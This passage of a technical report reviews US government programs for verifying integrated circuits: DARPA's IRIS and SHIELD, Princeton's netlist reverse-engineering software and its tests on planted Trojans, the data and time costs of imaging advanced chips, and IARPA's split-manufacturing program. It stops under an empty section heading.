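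DARPA put $30.0 million into IRIS in fiscal 2012, planned $18.5 million for 2013 and requested $6.0 million for 2014. A third phase was smaller still. In March 2016 Boeing won $2.3 million, with an option for $2.1 million more, according to DARPA's *Integrity and Reliability of Integrate CircuitS (IRIS)* (2016), and DARPA awarded the University of Southern California about $691,000. A grant of about $264,000 to the researcher Yu Cao ran until May 2018, according to the Arizona Board of Regents' *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS) Phase III*.

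### The results DARPA reported

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013), part of its fiscal 2014 budget request, lists what the researchers had achieved by the end of fiscal 2012. They could resolve the design features of a 90-nanometer chip without destroying it and identify the connections between logic cells in 90-nanometer designs. They had also used a laser to observe charge flowing in a 90-nanometer device and derived the functions of unaltered digital and mixed-signal chips at 45 nanometers. For their reliability work, they had used reduced samples of digital chips at 90 nanometers and mixed-signal chips at 130 nanometers.

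DARPA didn't say what the researchers started from in the 45-nanometer work, which looks like the most impressive result. The agency's plans for the following year included deriving a netlist from non-destructive images and demonstrating non-destructive techniques for reverse engineering a digital chip. If nobody had done either yet, the 45-nanometer work probably began with something other than images of an intact chip, such as a supplied netlist or a delayered specimen. The chips were also unaltered, so the demonstration couldn't show whether the method finds Trojans. DARPA planned to try modified 45-nanometer chips in 2013.

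The researchers' imaging in 2012 resolved features at the 90-nanometer node, which had been the most advanced in 2005. That put it about seven years behind the newest chips, but weapons stay in service so long that it would still be useful on many of their parts.

DARPA gave no probability of detection or false alarm for any of these demonstrations. It also left out the size of the circuits, the time the work took, and how many samples a "reduced" sample contained. In TRUST's first year, its metrics team had published its scoring rules. DARPA's fiscal 2014 plans for IRIS still listed establishing "advanced metrics" to evaluate performers' work for possible transfer to users, although DARPA may already have had simpler ones.

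### The optical microscope at Crane

DARPA (2014) announced on September 30 that SRI International, a nonprofit research institute, had provided its Advanced Scanning Optical Microscope to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Crane, Indiana, a Navy laboratory that still does this kind of work. The microscope scans a chip with an extremely narrow infrared laser beam to show how the chip is built and how its circuits function, down to single transistors.

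These microscopes use infrared because silicon blocks visible light but lets longer wavelengths through. The operator typically exposes the back of the chip, where the beam can reach the transistors without first meeting the metal wiring. As the beam scans the chip, a detector records the light reflected from boundaries between materials, producing an image of the layout.

If the chip is running, the reflected light also varies with its activity, because charge moving through a transistor slightly changes how the silicon bends and absorbs light. The operator holds the beam on one spot, runs the same test program many times, and averages the measurements to recover the faint signal. Repeating this across the chip shows which parts of the circuit switch and when. The 2012 experiment on charge in a 90-nanometer device appears to have used the same effect.

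DARPA wrote that the microscope probes circuits "at nanometer levels," which overstates what infrared light can resolve. A lens can't focus light to a spot much smaller than λ/(2 × NA), where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens handles. The shortest wavelength that passes easily through silicon is about 1,100 nanometers. With a lens pressed against the chip, NA can approach silicon's refractive index of about 3.5, which gives a limit of roughly 160 nanometers. That is enough to separate most neighboring transistors on a 90-nanometer chip, but on the most advanced chips of 2014 a single spot would cover several. Wiring is also hard to trace with infrared because the lowest metal lines hide those behind them.

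DARPA expected engineers at Crane to use the microscope for forensic work, including on chips that law enforcement had confiscated, and it presented the transfer mainly as a step against counterfeits. Counterfeits are generally easier to detect than Trojans. A relabeled chip may have the wrong layout altogether, and a used one may show wear in many places, but a Trojan can be a few extra gates among millions. DARPA also wrote that tools like the microscope let engineers identify modifications to a chip, but it didn't cite a case in which they had.

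### The virtual lab and the laser repair

Analyzing a chip produces large volumes of data, which laboratories in different states must share to work on the same problem. On December 9, DARPA (2014) described a "virtual lab" for this purpose, which linked researchers at the Naval Surface Warfare Center and the Air Force Research Laboratory. It combined chip design software with a file-sharing system, and a website connected the government researchers with IRIS performers in companies and universities. The performers ran DARPA's test articles under loads like those of normal operation and used the results to develop reliability tools.

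The announcement described one case in which researchers from Crane, the Air Force laboratory at Wright-Patterson and ISI studied microchips that behaved erratically. They found the design fault responsible and corrected it by physically altering the circuitry with a 1340-nanometer laser. The chip still worked afterward. Engineers traditionally make such changes with a focused ion beam, which can destroy the chip. Silicon absorbs very little light at 1340 nanometers, so the laser can pass through it and deliver its energy to the circuit. DARPA called the technique proprietary and didn't explain what the laser had changed.

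Tracing a malfunction to one fault and fixing it inside a finished chip takes skill, but finding a Trojan is a different problem. The researchers knew something was wrong because the chip behaved erratically, and they could trace that behavior to its source, whereas a well-made Trojan does nothing unusual until it is triggered.

The researchers may also have known the design, because ISI was part of the team and made the program's test articles, and the chip may have been one of them. If so, the case was closer to TRUST's problem than to the one IRIS was meant to solve. DARPA didn't identify the chip or give its process node.

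DARPA argued that the laser method also preserves a chip's value as evidence. This argument is more convincing for diagnosis than for repair, because repairing a circuit alters the evidence even if the chip still works. An examiner who only needs to find the fault can stop before the repair.

Both 2014 announcements came from the agency that had paid for the work. They establish that the Navy received the microscope and that the laboratories worked together, but neither gives the rate at which the tools detect hidden changes, their false alarm rate or the number of chips examined. Kerry Bernstein, the DARPA program manager, was cautious in December, saying that the numbers "don't seem to be on our side" given how widespread and vulnerable chips were.

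### A tag to reduce the need for inspection

By then DARPA was also funding SHIELD (Supply Chain Hardware Intercepts for Electronics Defense), a new program that built on IRIS and aimed to avoid some of this inspection. In its February 2015 budget request, DARPA described existing methods of detecting counterfeits as expensive, time-consuming and of limited effectiveness. SHIELD would place a microscopic second chip, called a dielet, inside the package of each part. The dielet would carry a unique encrypted identity and protection against tampering. An inspector would check a part by holding a coil very close to the package to power and read the dielet. DARPA put $5.0 million into SHIELD in fiscal 2014 and requested $27.0 million for 2016.

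A dielet can confirm that a part is the one its maker shipped, but it can't reveal a Trojan that was already in the part when it shipped. It also doesn't help with chips already in weapons and warehouses, because those chips don't have one.

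## Software that recovers a circuit's function

IRIS aimed to derive a chip's function from little more than a data sheet, which required software as well as microscopes. Even perfect imaging yields only a netlist, and someone must then work out which of its thousands of gates add two numbers and which store the result. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2013), a four-page conference paper by researchers at Princeton University, describes a way to automate much of this work. The Princeton researchers extended the method with colleagues from the University of California, Berkeley, and SRI International in a journal paper, *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, which appeared online in December 2013 and in print in 2014.

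### What a netlist leaves out

A netlist does not identify the designer's names, the modules, or the words, which are groups of bits that the chip handles together, such as the 16 bits of a number. Design software also optimizes the circuit, sometimes merging gates from neighboring modules. The rest of a module may then no longer perform a standard function, as Gascón, Subramanyan and colleagues (2014) explain in *Template-based circuit understanding*.

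Software cannot recover all of the designer's original structure. *Leveraging FPGA Primitives to Improve Word Reconstruction during Netlist Reverse Engineering* (McKendrick, Simpson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a processor's instruction. One designer may store it in a single register (a row of storage cells), while another may use one register for the operation and others for its arguments. Both designs produce the same netlist, so no software can determine which one the designer wrote. At best, an analyst can produce a correct and useful description that may differ from the original.

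### From loose gates to an adder

The method starts with small circuits that designers repeat for each bit of a word. For every gate, the software traces backward and finds sets of signals that completely determine the gate's output. Subramanyan and colleagues considered only sets of up to six signals, because larger sets are far more numerous. Even so, gates averaged between 15 and 35 sets each.

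Each set defines a small logical function, which the software compares with a library of known functions, ignoring the order of the inputs. Because the wiring does not have to match, the method avoids the false alarm that Tatum's program raised over two equivalent XOR gates.

The software then looks for matching pieces that fit together. Pieces that share a control signal may form a multiplexer, which passes on one of several words. If the output of each piece feeds the next, they may form an adder.

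Suppose that a netlist contains these ten gates among thousands of others (the example is invented):

| Gate | Operation | Input wires | Output wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | XOR | 1, 2 | 6 |
| G2 | XOR | 6, 5 | 7 |
| G3 | AND | 1, 2 | 8 |
| G4 | AND | 6, 5 | 9 |
| G5 | OR | 8, 9 | 10 |
| G6 | XOR | 3, 4 | 11 |
| G7 | XOR | 11, 10 | 12 |
| G8 | AND | 3, 4 | 13 |
| G9 | AND | 11, 10 | 14 |
| G10 | OR | 13, 14 | 15 |

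The software traces wire 10 back through G5, G4, G3 and G1 to wires 1, 2 and 5. Those three wires have eight possible combinations of values, and wire 10 is 1 whenever at least two of them are 1, which is the rule for the carry when adding three bits. The function is the same as the library's carry, though the library may build it from different gates. Wire 7 depends on the same three wires and is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, which is the rule for the sum.

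G6 to G10 do the same with wires 3, 4 and 10. Since wire 10 is the carry from the first five gates, the two groups form a chain, and the software reports a two-bit adder. Wire 7 is the lower bit of the result, wire 12 is the higher bit, and wire 15 is the final carry.

The ten gates are now one module, and the analyst knows that wires 7 and 12 belong to the same word. The adder alone doesn't show whether wire 1 belongs to the same input number as wire 3 or wire 4, because the sum is the same either way. The registers that supply those wires may show which pairing is correct.

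### Words and larger modules

The software uses each known word to find others. It marks every bit of the known word with a symbol, tries fixed values on a few control wires, and simulates the gates that the word feeds. If every wire in a candidate group then carries the symbol or its inverse, the group is probably a word too. This technique comes from *WordRev* (Li, Gascón and colleagues, 2013). The conference paper used a simpler version, which started with 758 words in its largest circuit and found another 2,461.

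The gates between words are candidates for larger modules. Such a module may add or subtract depending on its control signals, so the software searches for a control setting that makes the module match a library circuit for every possible input. It identified the arithmetic unit of an 8051 microcontroller this way, after the researchers had studied the chip's instruction set to learn which operations the unit performed.

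Matching a circuit against a library fails when a designer builds something unusual. Gascón and colleagues found a 22-bit counter that restarts after 3,145,728 steps. A designer could describe it in fewer than ten lines of code, but no library is likely to contain it. Their method lets the analyst supply a template of the expected behavior, and the software works out details such as the order of the wires.

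The software identifies counters and memories by their wiring and checks their behavior. In a counter that counts up, each bit flips only when all the lower bits are 1, so each bit's storage cell must receive signals from the cells for all the lower bits. The software finds sets of cells with this pattern and tests whether they count. For a small memory, it checks that every address selects exactly one cell.

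These searches run independently and often assign the same gate to several modules. On some of the larger circuits they produced tens of thousands of modules, too many for a person to read. The journal version therefore selects modules that don't overlap and that together cover as many gates as possible.

### The test results

Subramanyan and colleagues tested the method on eight circuits, five of them from OpenCores, a public collection of chip designs. The table shows the share of gates that the software placed in a module. The gate counts are from the conference paper, and three of the circuits differed slightly in the journal paper.

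| Circuit | Gates | Covered, conference paper | Covered, journal paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip router | 944 | 53% | 64% |
| Voting machine controller | 1,291 | 51% | 45% |
| Open8 processor | 1,807 | 66% | 62% |
| 8080 processor | 2,258 | 59% | 61% |
| PIC microcontroller | 3,466 | 70% | 65% |
| 16-bit MIPS processor | 6,986 | 93% | 93% |
| 8051 microcontroller | 8,093 | 70% | 76% |
| 32-bit floating-point unit | 14,291 | 85% | 73% |

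In the conference paper, the software covered 51 to 93 percent of the gates in each circuit without manual work. Overall, it covered 78 percent of 39,136 gates in less than 16 minutes on one computer. According to the paper's text, coverage of the three largest circuits was above 75 percent, but its table lists 70 percent for the 8051. The overall figure is consistent with the table.

The method works best on the datapath, the part of a chip that moves multi-bit words and calculates with them, because its circuits repeat for every bit. Control logic, which determines what the chip does next, is irregular and makes up a larger share of the smaller circuits.

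The conference paper reported 129 adders and subtractors in the floating-point unit. The journal version reported 130 before overlaps were removed and 37 afterward, so most of the original 129 were probably competing explanations of the same gates.

### What a covered gate tells an analyst

If the software covers a gate, the analyst knows that it belongs to, say, a multiplexer with certain inputs and outputs. The analyst still doesn't know what the data mean, why the chip selects between them, or whether the designer thought of those gates as a multiplexer. Many of the modules also have only tens of gates each.

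Coverage doesn't prove that a gate is harmless either, because Trojans consist of ordinary parts. The journal paper shows this with two Trojans that the researchers added to their test circuits. In the voting machine, a secret sequence of seven key presses sends all later votes to a chosen candidate. This Trojan used 56 gates and 9 storage cells. The software found two additional multiplexers and a register, which together replaced the voter's choice with a stored one.

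The Trojan in the 8051 was smaller, with 25 gates and 11 storage cells. After the processor executes an XOR instruction five times in a row, the Trojan forces the results of the processor's calculations to zero. The software found the counter that tracks the repetitions and the gates that set the results to zero.

The software doesn't flag Trojans, so a person has to notice that these modules have no legitimate purpose. Subramanyan and colleagues wrote that an analyst would "very likely" have discovered the one in the voting machine, but they didn't have an independent analyst try. They also knew what they had planted and could compare the results with those for the clean circuit, which the buyer of a suspect chip can't do. Still, the software summarized the clean 8051 in 350 modules, only five of them counters, and 350 modules are far easier to review than 8,000 gates.

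*Detecting Hardware Trojans* (Malik 2015) describes another approach, which Malik developed with Burcin Cakir. It simulates the circuit and flags gates whose signals have little statistical connection to the rest, which is usual for gates in a dormant Trojan. On eight test circuits, it flagged 27 to 100 percent of each Trojan's gates and correctly left 94 to 99 percent of the other gates unflagged.

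That still leaves many false alarms on a large circuit. The largest of the eight was an encryption circuit with 164,800 gates and storage cells. The method passed 98 percent of the legitimate ones, so it would have flagged about 3,300 by mistake. This 2 percent error rate is about 20 times the limit in TRUST's first phase, although TRUST counted transistors rather than gates.

### A larger chip, and who paid

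The journal paper also covers a chip with 375,090 gates, which it calls BigSoC for confidentiality. The researchers removed buffers, paired inverters and other gates that don't affect the logic, which left 168,730 gates. The searches for counters and shift registers still took too long, so the researchers split the chip into seven parts using its data sheet and reset signals.

The software covered 68 percent of the simplified chip, and between 62 and 88 percent of each part, in about two hours. Coverage was highest for the display controller, where a single structure accounted for more than 12,000 of the 19,422 gates. The researchers knew the chip contained a display controller, so they wrote a search specifically for that structure. BigSoC therefore needed more human direction than the conference paper's eight circuits.

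Malik says the 375,000-gate test case, which he labels ITAG1B, came from DARPA. "ITAG" matches the initials of IRIS Test Article Generation, the name of ISI's contract, so ISI probably made the test case. The researchers received its netlist, so they didn't have to image anything. They had built the eight smaller circuits with a 45-nanometer cell library. This makes it more likely that the 45-nanometer result DARPA reported for 2012 began with a supplied netlist, although DARPA didn't name the team.

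DARPA funded the work in the conference paper through IRIS, according to a note in that paper. The journal paper mentions IRIS but has no funding statement. Malik's slides credit the program and collaborators from all three institutions, so IRIS probably supported the journal paper too. Gascón and colleagues acknowledge partial support from the National Science Foundation and don't mention DARPA.

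### The field in 2026

Other researchers have since adapted these methods to FPGAs. Narayanan, Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists*, identified 34 to 100 percent of the gates in a set of real designs. McKendrick and colleagues used an FPGA's built-in adders, memories and multipliers as clues to which bits form a word. They scored the results by how closely the recovered words matched the designer's own, which coverage does not measure. The clues raised the average score from 0.80 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match.

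The survey by Karadağ and colleagues, published in March 2026, includes 77 papers on netlists. Most of them, like the work of Subramanyan and colleagues, concern dividing a netlist into groups and identifying the modules. Few go on to recover the algorithm that the modules carry out. The only method in the literature for the last step, working out what the algorithm is for, is manual analysis by experts. Newer papers often use neural networks, but the survey found limited progress overall, and some problems that researchers identified in 1999 remain central.

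Almost all the methods also assume an error-free netlist, which imaging rarely provides. In the adder example, a single break in wire 10 between G5 and the gates it feeds would leave the software with two unrelated fragments instead of a chain it could follow.

Researchers also find it hard to build on one another's work. They said they had provided software, data or other materials for 31 of the 187 papers in the survey. These materials made up 30 separate sets, and Karadağ and colleagues could obtain at least part of 25. Eighteen papers had both testable results and the software to test them. The team reproduced key results for seven of these papers, five of them on netlists. Those seven are 39 percent of the papers the team could test and 4 percent of all the papers in the survey.

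Most of the failures came from missing materials, such as test circuits or the programs that calculated the scores, so they don't show that the published results were wrong. Two undergraduate assistants did the testing without help from the original authors, spending about six hours on each set. According to the survey, export rules, licenses and funders' restrictions may keep some researchers from releasing their work. Short papers are another problem, since 50 of the 77 on netlists have eight pages or fewer.

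The survey lists no public software for either paper by Subramanyan and colleagues, and according to McKendrick and colleagues, the *WordRev* tool was never released. Gascón and colleagues put their test circuits online in 2014, but the survey team could not obtain them. To check the 51 to 93 percent figure, a laboratory would have to write the software again from the published description.

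## IARPA's RAVEN program and the problem of imaging an advanced chip quickly

The Princeton software took a netlist as input, but someone who has only the chip must image it first. IARPA's RAVEN program addressed that step in the mid-2010s. This reference does not establish RAVEN's targets, performers or results. Simple arithmetic and published work on other large samples show why imaging an advanced chip quickly is hard. The arithmetic uses illustrative round numbers for chip size, resolution and deadline, not RAVEN's requirements.

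### A petabyte from one chip

Suppose a chip measures one square centimeter, and its transistors and wiring are 10 micrometers (a hundredth of a millimeter) deep. An inspector wants a three-dimensional image made of cubes 10 nanometers on each edge. A centimeter is 10 million nanometers, so the image is a million cubes long, a million wide and 1,000 deep:

1,000,000 × 1,000,000 × 1,000 = 10¹⁵ cubes

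At one byte per cube, the image takes up a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Finishing it in 30 days means recording about 386 million cubes per second without stopping.

In general, the time needed is:

time = (area × depth) ÷ (edge³ × speed)

Finer detail greatly increases the size of the image and the time needed to record it. Halving the edge of each cube to 5 nanometers doubles the number of cubes in each of three directions, so the image has eight times as many. It takes up 8 petabytes and requires 240 days at the same speed. To keep to 30 days, the inspector would have to record 3.1 billion cubes a second or image only an eighth of the chip, a square about 3.5 millimeters on a side. A small area may be enough for someone who already suspects a particular circuit, but a Trojan could be anywhere on the chip.

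Storage is a minor expense. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) puts the price of hard disks at about $11 per terabyte in 2023. At that price, one petabyte costs about $11,000 and eight petabytes cost about $88,000.

### How small the cubes have to be

Wire pitch, the width of one wire plus the gap beside it, is a better guide to the resolution an inspector needs than the name of the process node, because nothing on a "2-nanometer" chip measures 2 nanometers. According to *An assessment of the resolution limitation due to radiation-damage*, by Howells, Beetz and colleagues, an image made up of cubes can resolve a pattern that repeats every two cubes. Cubes 10 nanometers on a side are therefore just small enough for a pitch of 20 nanometers, with one cube for the wire and one for the gap.

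That leaves no margin for error. Wires won't line up neatly with the cubes, and a single noisy cube could look like a break or a short circuit. The table uses four cubes per pitch instead.

| Process node | Tightest wire pitch | Cube edge | Data per chip | Cubes per second for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 40 nm | 10 nm | 1 petabyte | 386 million |
| 5 nm | 30 nm | 7.5 nm | 2.4 petabytes | 910 million |
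| 3 nm | 24 nm | 6 nm | 4.6 petabytes | 1.8 billion |
| 2 nm | 20 nm | 5 nm | 8 petabytes | 3.1 billion |

The pitches are typical or projected figures, and real products differ. Intel's 18A process, a rival to the 2-nanometer node, has a pitch of 32 nanometers.

### Why one electron beam is too slow

A conventional scanning electron microscope records one pixel at a time. Eberle, Mikula and colleagues calculated in *High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* (2015) that imaging a cubic millimeter of tissue in 4-nanometer cubes would take almost 25 years at 20 million pixels a second. The chip in this example has the same volume. Imaging it in 10-nanometer cubes at the same speed would take about 579 days, 19 times the 30 days allowed.

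Scanning faster causes other problems. Each pixel needs enough electrons to stand out from the noise, so a beam that spends less time on each pixel needs a higher current. But electrons repel one another, so crowding more of them into a beam blurs it. Detectors also have a speed limit, partly because electrons with different energies reach them at different times.

Eberle and colleagues used a microscope with 61 electron beams side by side, each with its own detector. Spreading the electrons over many beams reduces the blurring. The microscope recorded 450 million pixels a second on mouse brain and 720 million on a silicon test chip, with pixels of 3.8 nanometers. The second figure is nearly twice the rate needed to image the chip in 30 days, but the test chip carried only simple calibration patterns, and the rate doesn't include the time between images.

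### What happens over months of imaging

Neuroscientists have had to solve much the same problem to trace the connections between nerve cells. The largest volume they can image at the necessary resolution is about one cubic millimeter, according to *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects*. They have also published how long the work takes, so brain tissue is a useful comparison for a chip of the same volume.

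Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues cut a piece of human brain into 5,019 slices, averaging 34 nanometers thick, and imaged them with a 61-beam microscope for *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. The images had pixels 4 nanometers wide and totaled 1.4 petabytes. Imaging took 326 days, according to *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* (Jain, 2024). That averages about 50 million bytes a second, roughly an eighth of the rate for the 30-day chip.

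IARPA had its own brain-imaging project, MICrONS, according to *Oligodendrocyte precursor cells ingest axons in the mouse neocortex*. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's largest dataset, a cubic millimeter of mouse brain. Five microscopes took about six months to image 26,652 slices and produced 2 petabytes of raw data. These were transmission microscopes, which send electrons through a thin slice and capture a whole frame at once.

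Yin, Brittain and colleagues (2020), in *A petascale automated imaging pipeline for mapping neuronal circuits*, explain where the time goes in that system, which by then had six microscopes:

- While capturing images, the six together record 3 billion pixels a second.
- Moving the sample, correcting images and checking quality reduce this to 600 million.
- The microscopes run about 65 percent of the time, which leaves 390 million.
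- Operators had to repeat about 10 percent of the imaging, which leaves about 355 million.
- Neighboring images overlap by 9 percent in each direction, which leaves about 290 million.

The final rate is about a tenth of the advertised one, so imaging the chip would take 40 days instead of four.

A faster camera shortens only part of the imaging time. In *Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy*, Zheng, Own and colleagues (2024) cut the exposure time of a similar microscope from 120 milliseconds to 40. This tripled the capture rate from 300 million to 900 million pixels a second, but the overall rate, which includes the time spent moving the sample and changing slices, rose only from 188 million to 297 million. They gained more by steering the beam to nine neighboring spots before moving the sample. They projected that four such microscopes,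 running 65 percent of the time, could image a cubic millimeter of tissue in 37 days. In practice, one or two of the four were usually under repair or in use for testing.

An inspector can also buy more microscopes. The speeds and prices in the table below come from Collins and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Microscope | Tissue imaged per month | Price | Number needed for 1 mm³ in a month | Total price |
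|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61-beam scanning | 0.095 mm³ | $4 million | 11 | $44 million |
| Automated transmission | 0.028 mm³ | $250,000 | 36 | $9 million |
| Transmission with beam steering (projected) | 0.3 mm³ | $500,000 | 4 | $2 million |

The projected speed in the last row assumes no downtime. At 65 percent uptime, the laboratory would need five of those microscopes.

The cheaper microscopes are poorly suited to chips because they need slices thin enough for electrons to pass through. Cutting a square centimeter of silicon, glass and metal that thinly would be much harder than cutting brain tissue set in resin. A scanning microscope only needs an exposed surface, so a laboratory can image the chip, remove a little material and image it again. According to Yin and colleagues, makers originally designed multibeam scanning microscopes for the chip industry, including for reverse engineering.

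A serious drawback of removing material, however, is that a laboratory can't image a chip surface again once it's gone. The MICrONS team still had its slices, so it could repeat a tenth of its imaging.

### Imaging layers instead of cubes

A chip consists of distinct layers, so an inspector may not need 1,000 slices. Conventional delayering takes one image of each layer. A chip with 15 layers of wiring, each with a layer of vias beneath it, would need 30 images of a trillion pixels each, which is 33 times less data than the full set of cubes. Capturing them at 386 million pixels a second would take about 22 hours. Halving the pixel size would only quadruple the work, because the number of layers stays the same.

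The difficulty then lies in preparing the sample rather than imaging it. The operator has to stop at the right depth across a full centimeter, 30 times, and the lowest layers of an advanced chip are only tens of nanometers thick. Thin slices allow more error, because software can piece a layer together from several slices if the surface is slightly tilted.

One compromise is to make the slices thicker than the pixels are wide. The brain researchers made theirs about eight to ten times as thick. On the example chip, 30-nanometer slices with 10-nanometer pixels would cut the data to a third.

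### X-rays and the fourth power

X-rays can image the layers without removing them, which is why TRUST had an X-ray team. But with X-rays, the exposure needed for finer detail rises even faster. Howells and colleagues calculated that the required dose is proportional to 1/d⁴, where d is the size of the smallest detail. A cube half as wide is also half as thick, so it disturbs the X-ray wave half as much, and the intensity of the scattered signal falls to a quarter. The smaller cube also intercepts only a quarter as many X-rays. The signal is therefore one-sixteenth as strong, and the microscope needs 16 times the exposure.

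Combining views from many angles need not increase the total exposure, because each view can be correspondingly fainter. Howells and colleagues tested the fourth-power rule on freeze-dried yeast and found good agreement, although some of their other data followed a power as low as 3.1. At that power, imaging details half the size would take about nine times the exposure. Du, Gürsoy and Jacobsen (2020) report in *Near, far, wherever you are* that calculations of exposure and resolution also agreed well with experiments on integrated circuits.

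Radiation damage usually limits the resolution for biological samples, but Howells and colleagues expected the limit for harder materials to be the power of the X-ray source. If so, under the fourth-power rule, a source that could image the example chip at 10 nanometers in 30 days would need 480 days at 5 nanometers. They expected a purpose-built beam line and other upgrades at a synchrotron, a large accelerator that produces intense X-rays, to cut their exposure times by a factor of about 1,000. By the same rule, a thousandfold increase in X-rays makes the smallest visible detail only 5.6 times smaller.

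### From images to wires

Collins and colleagues consider processing the images a larger bottleneck than taking them, at least for brain tissue. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that their software sometimes joined separate cells and sometimes broke one cell into pieces. On a chip, the same mistakes would appear as false short circuits and false breaks in wires.

Reducing false joins between nerve cells increased false breaks within them. In a sample of 104 nerve cells, one software setting required an average of 400 corrections per cell for false joins and 238 for false breaks. Another setting required 257 for false joins and 504 for false breaks. The full dataset contains about 57,000 cells of all types, and the researchers judged that a single laboratory could not feasibly correct everything by hand.

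Chips should be easier to trace than brain tissue because their wires run in flat layers, mostly in straight lines, and their standard cells repeat. But a chip inspector has less room for error, because one wrong connection in a netlist can change what a circuit appears to do, while a neuroscientist can learn a good deal from a map with some missing connections. An inspector who can check doubtful spots against the layout file can accept larger cubes or a faster, noisier scan.

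## IARPA's TIC program: splitting manufacture so that less inspection is needed

IARPA's Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC), announced in 2011, tried to reduce the need for such slow imaging and analysis by splitting chip manufacture between two factories. The untrusted factory would never see the whole circuit, so it would struggle to copy the design or work out where a malicious change would do harm.

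Dennis Polla, acting director of the IARPA office behind the program, briefed prospective contractors on July 27, 2011. Polla (2011), in *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, argued that American policy was not keeping up with the growth of the world's big foundries. He wanted intelligence agencies to have the best commercial chips with "near 100% assurance" that nobody had added malicious circuitry. A DARPA manager described TRUST and IRIS at the same event, and Polla asked for verification ideas that differed from those in the two programs.

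According to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford had already proposed split manufacturing to DARPA in a white paper around 2006, shortly before the agency started TRUST.

### How two factories make one chip

A factory builds a chip from the bottom up, so it can stop partway and let another factory finish. Engineers call the transistors and lowest wiring the front end of line, and the remaining wiring the back end. The work goes as follows:

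1. The designer lays out the whole chip, following design rules that combine both factories' processes.
2. The designer cuts the layout file at a chosen metal layer and sends the lower part to the advanced, untrusted factory. Polla expected this part to need 15 to 25 masks.
3. That factory makes the transistors and the first layer or two of wiring, then ships the unfinished wafers.
4. A trusted factory in the United States lines up its own masks with the existing metal and adds the rest of the wiring, using 1 to 8 masks.

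Advanced factories fill a via and the wire above it with metal in a single step, so the untrusted factory's work has to end with a wire. That wire must be wide enough for the trusted factory's via to land on. Perez and Pagliarini give the basic rule as w ≥ v + 2e, where w is the width of the wire, v is the width of the via, and e is the margin of metal required on each side. For example, if an older factory makes vias 100 nanometers wide and needs a 20-nanometer margin, the wires at the cut must be at least 140 nanometers wide, even if the advanced factory could make them much narrower.

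Upper wires are coarser than lower ones, so splitting the process at a high layer lets an older trusted factory finish the chip, but the untrusted factory then makes most of the connections. Splitting it just above the transistors hides nearly all the connections from the untrusted factory. Polla acknowledged that the lowest wiring takes the same manufacturing capability as the transistors. The most secure version of the scheme therefore needs a trusted factory almost as advanced as the foreign one, and the lack of such a factory was the reason for the program.

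Designers also have to redo any ready-made circuit block that a low cut passes through. Standard cells typically use two metal layers, and memories use four or five.

### What the untrusted factory can infer

The two-bit adder from the Princeton example shows how much the lower layers reveal. If the trusted factory adds only wires 6, 10 and 11, the untrusted factory sees all ten gates and the other wires. The outputs of G1, G5 and G6 are unconnected, as are six inputs (one each on G2 and G4, and two each on G7 and G9).

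If no gate takes the same signal twice, G2 has three possible sources. G4 has only two, because G5 already depends on G4 and feeding G5's output back into G4 would create a loop, which ordinary logic avoids. G7 and G9 can each take any of three pairs of signals. That leaves 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 possible circuits, only one of which is right.

An attacker in the factory doesn't have to try all the possible connections. Design software places connected gates close together to save space and time, so the nearest unconnected output is often the correct one. The types of gates are another clue. Two XORs, two ANDs and an OR are the usual parts of a one-bit adder, and here the set appears twice.

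The attacker may still not know what the circuit is adding. If the wires carrying numbers in and out of the adder also run through the upper layers, the adder could belong to a radar or a clock, as far as the attacker can tell. That may not matter to someone who only wants to make the sums wrong. But a Trojan that waits for a particular target or message must be connected to the right signal, and the attacker would have to find it.

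### The contractors and their chips

IARPA's *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* page lists seven prime contractors: Carnegie Mellon University, Cornell University, LGS Innovations, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon Vision Systems, Stanford University and the University of Southern California's ISI. IARPA's *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC) Program Broad Agency Announcement* (2011) gave a five-year schedule for moving from 130 nanometers to 22 nanometers, whereas Polla's briefing had given four years. The contractors shared wafers through MOSIS, and Sandia National Laboratories coordinated the work.

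By October 2013 the program had made chips at 130 nanometers and was moving to 65, with 28 planned for June 2014, according to Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* (2013). GlobalFoundries made the front end, and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, added the wiring. Six teams then added their own technologies on top, including an image sensor from Raytheon, high-frequency radio circuits from Northrop Grumman, and a new type of memory from Stanford. Much of the program was therefore about combining different technologies in one chip, as well as security.

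The split-manufactured chips worked. *Building trusted ICs using split fabrication* (Vaidyanathan, Das and colleagues, 2014) reported measurements of Carnegie Mellon's 130-nanometer test chips, in which splitting after the first metal layer reduced speed and increased area by a negligible amount. Perez and Pagliarini reviewed three demonstrations and put the loss of speed at about 5 percent and the share of faulty chips at about zero. One of the Carnegie Mellon designs, a small memory, took up 75 percent of the area of a conventionally made version and used 88 percent of the power, but those savings came from a different way of designing the memory, which the team didn't apply to the conventional chips.

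These results are weak evidence about yield, the share of usable chips in volume production. The team measured ten chips for the memory comparison, and a process that ruins one chip in five would still produce ten good ones in a row about 11 percent of the time. Perez and Pagliarini noted that nobody was mass-producing split chips, so their yield in mass production could not be measured. The demonstrations they describe were at 130 and 65 nanometers, still far from 22 nanometers.

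Faults are also harder to trace when two factories share the work. Walraven, Jenkins and colleagues, from Sandia and the chip company Novati, described finding faults in a split-foundry chip with eight metal layers, where metal made up more than 68 percent of the circuit area.

### Guessing the missing connections

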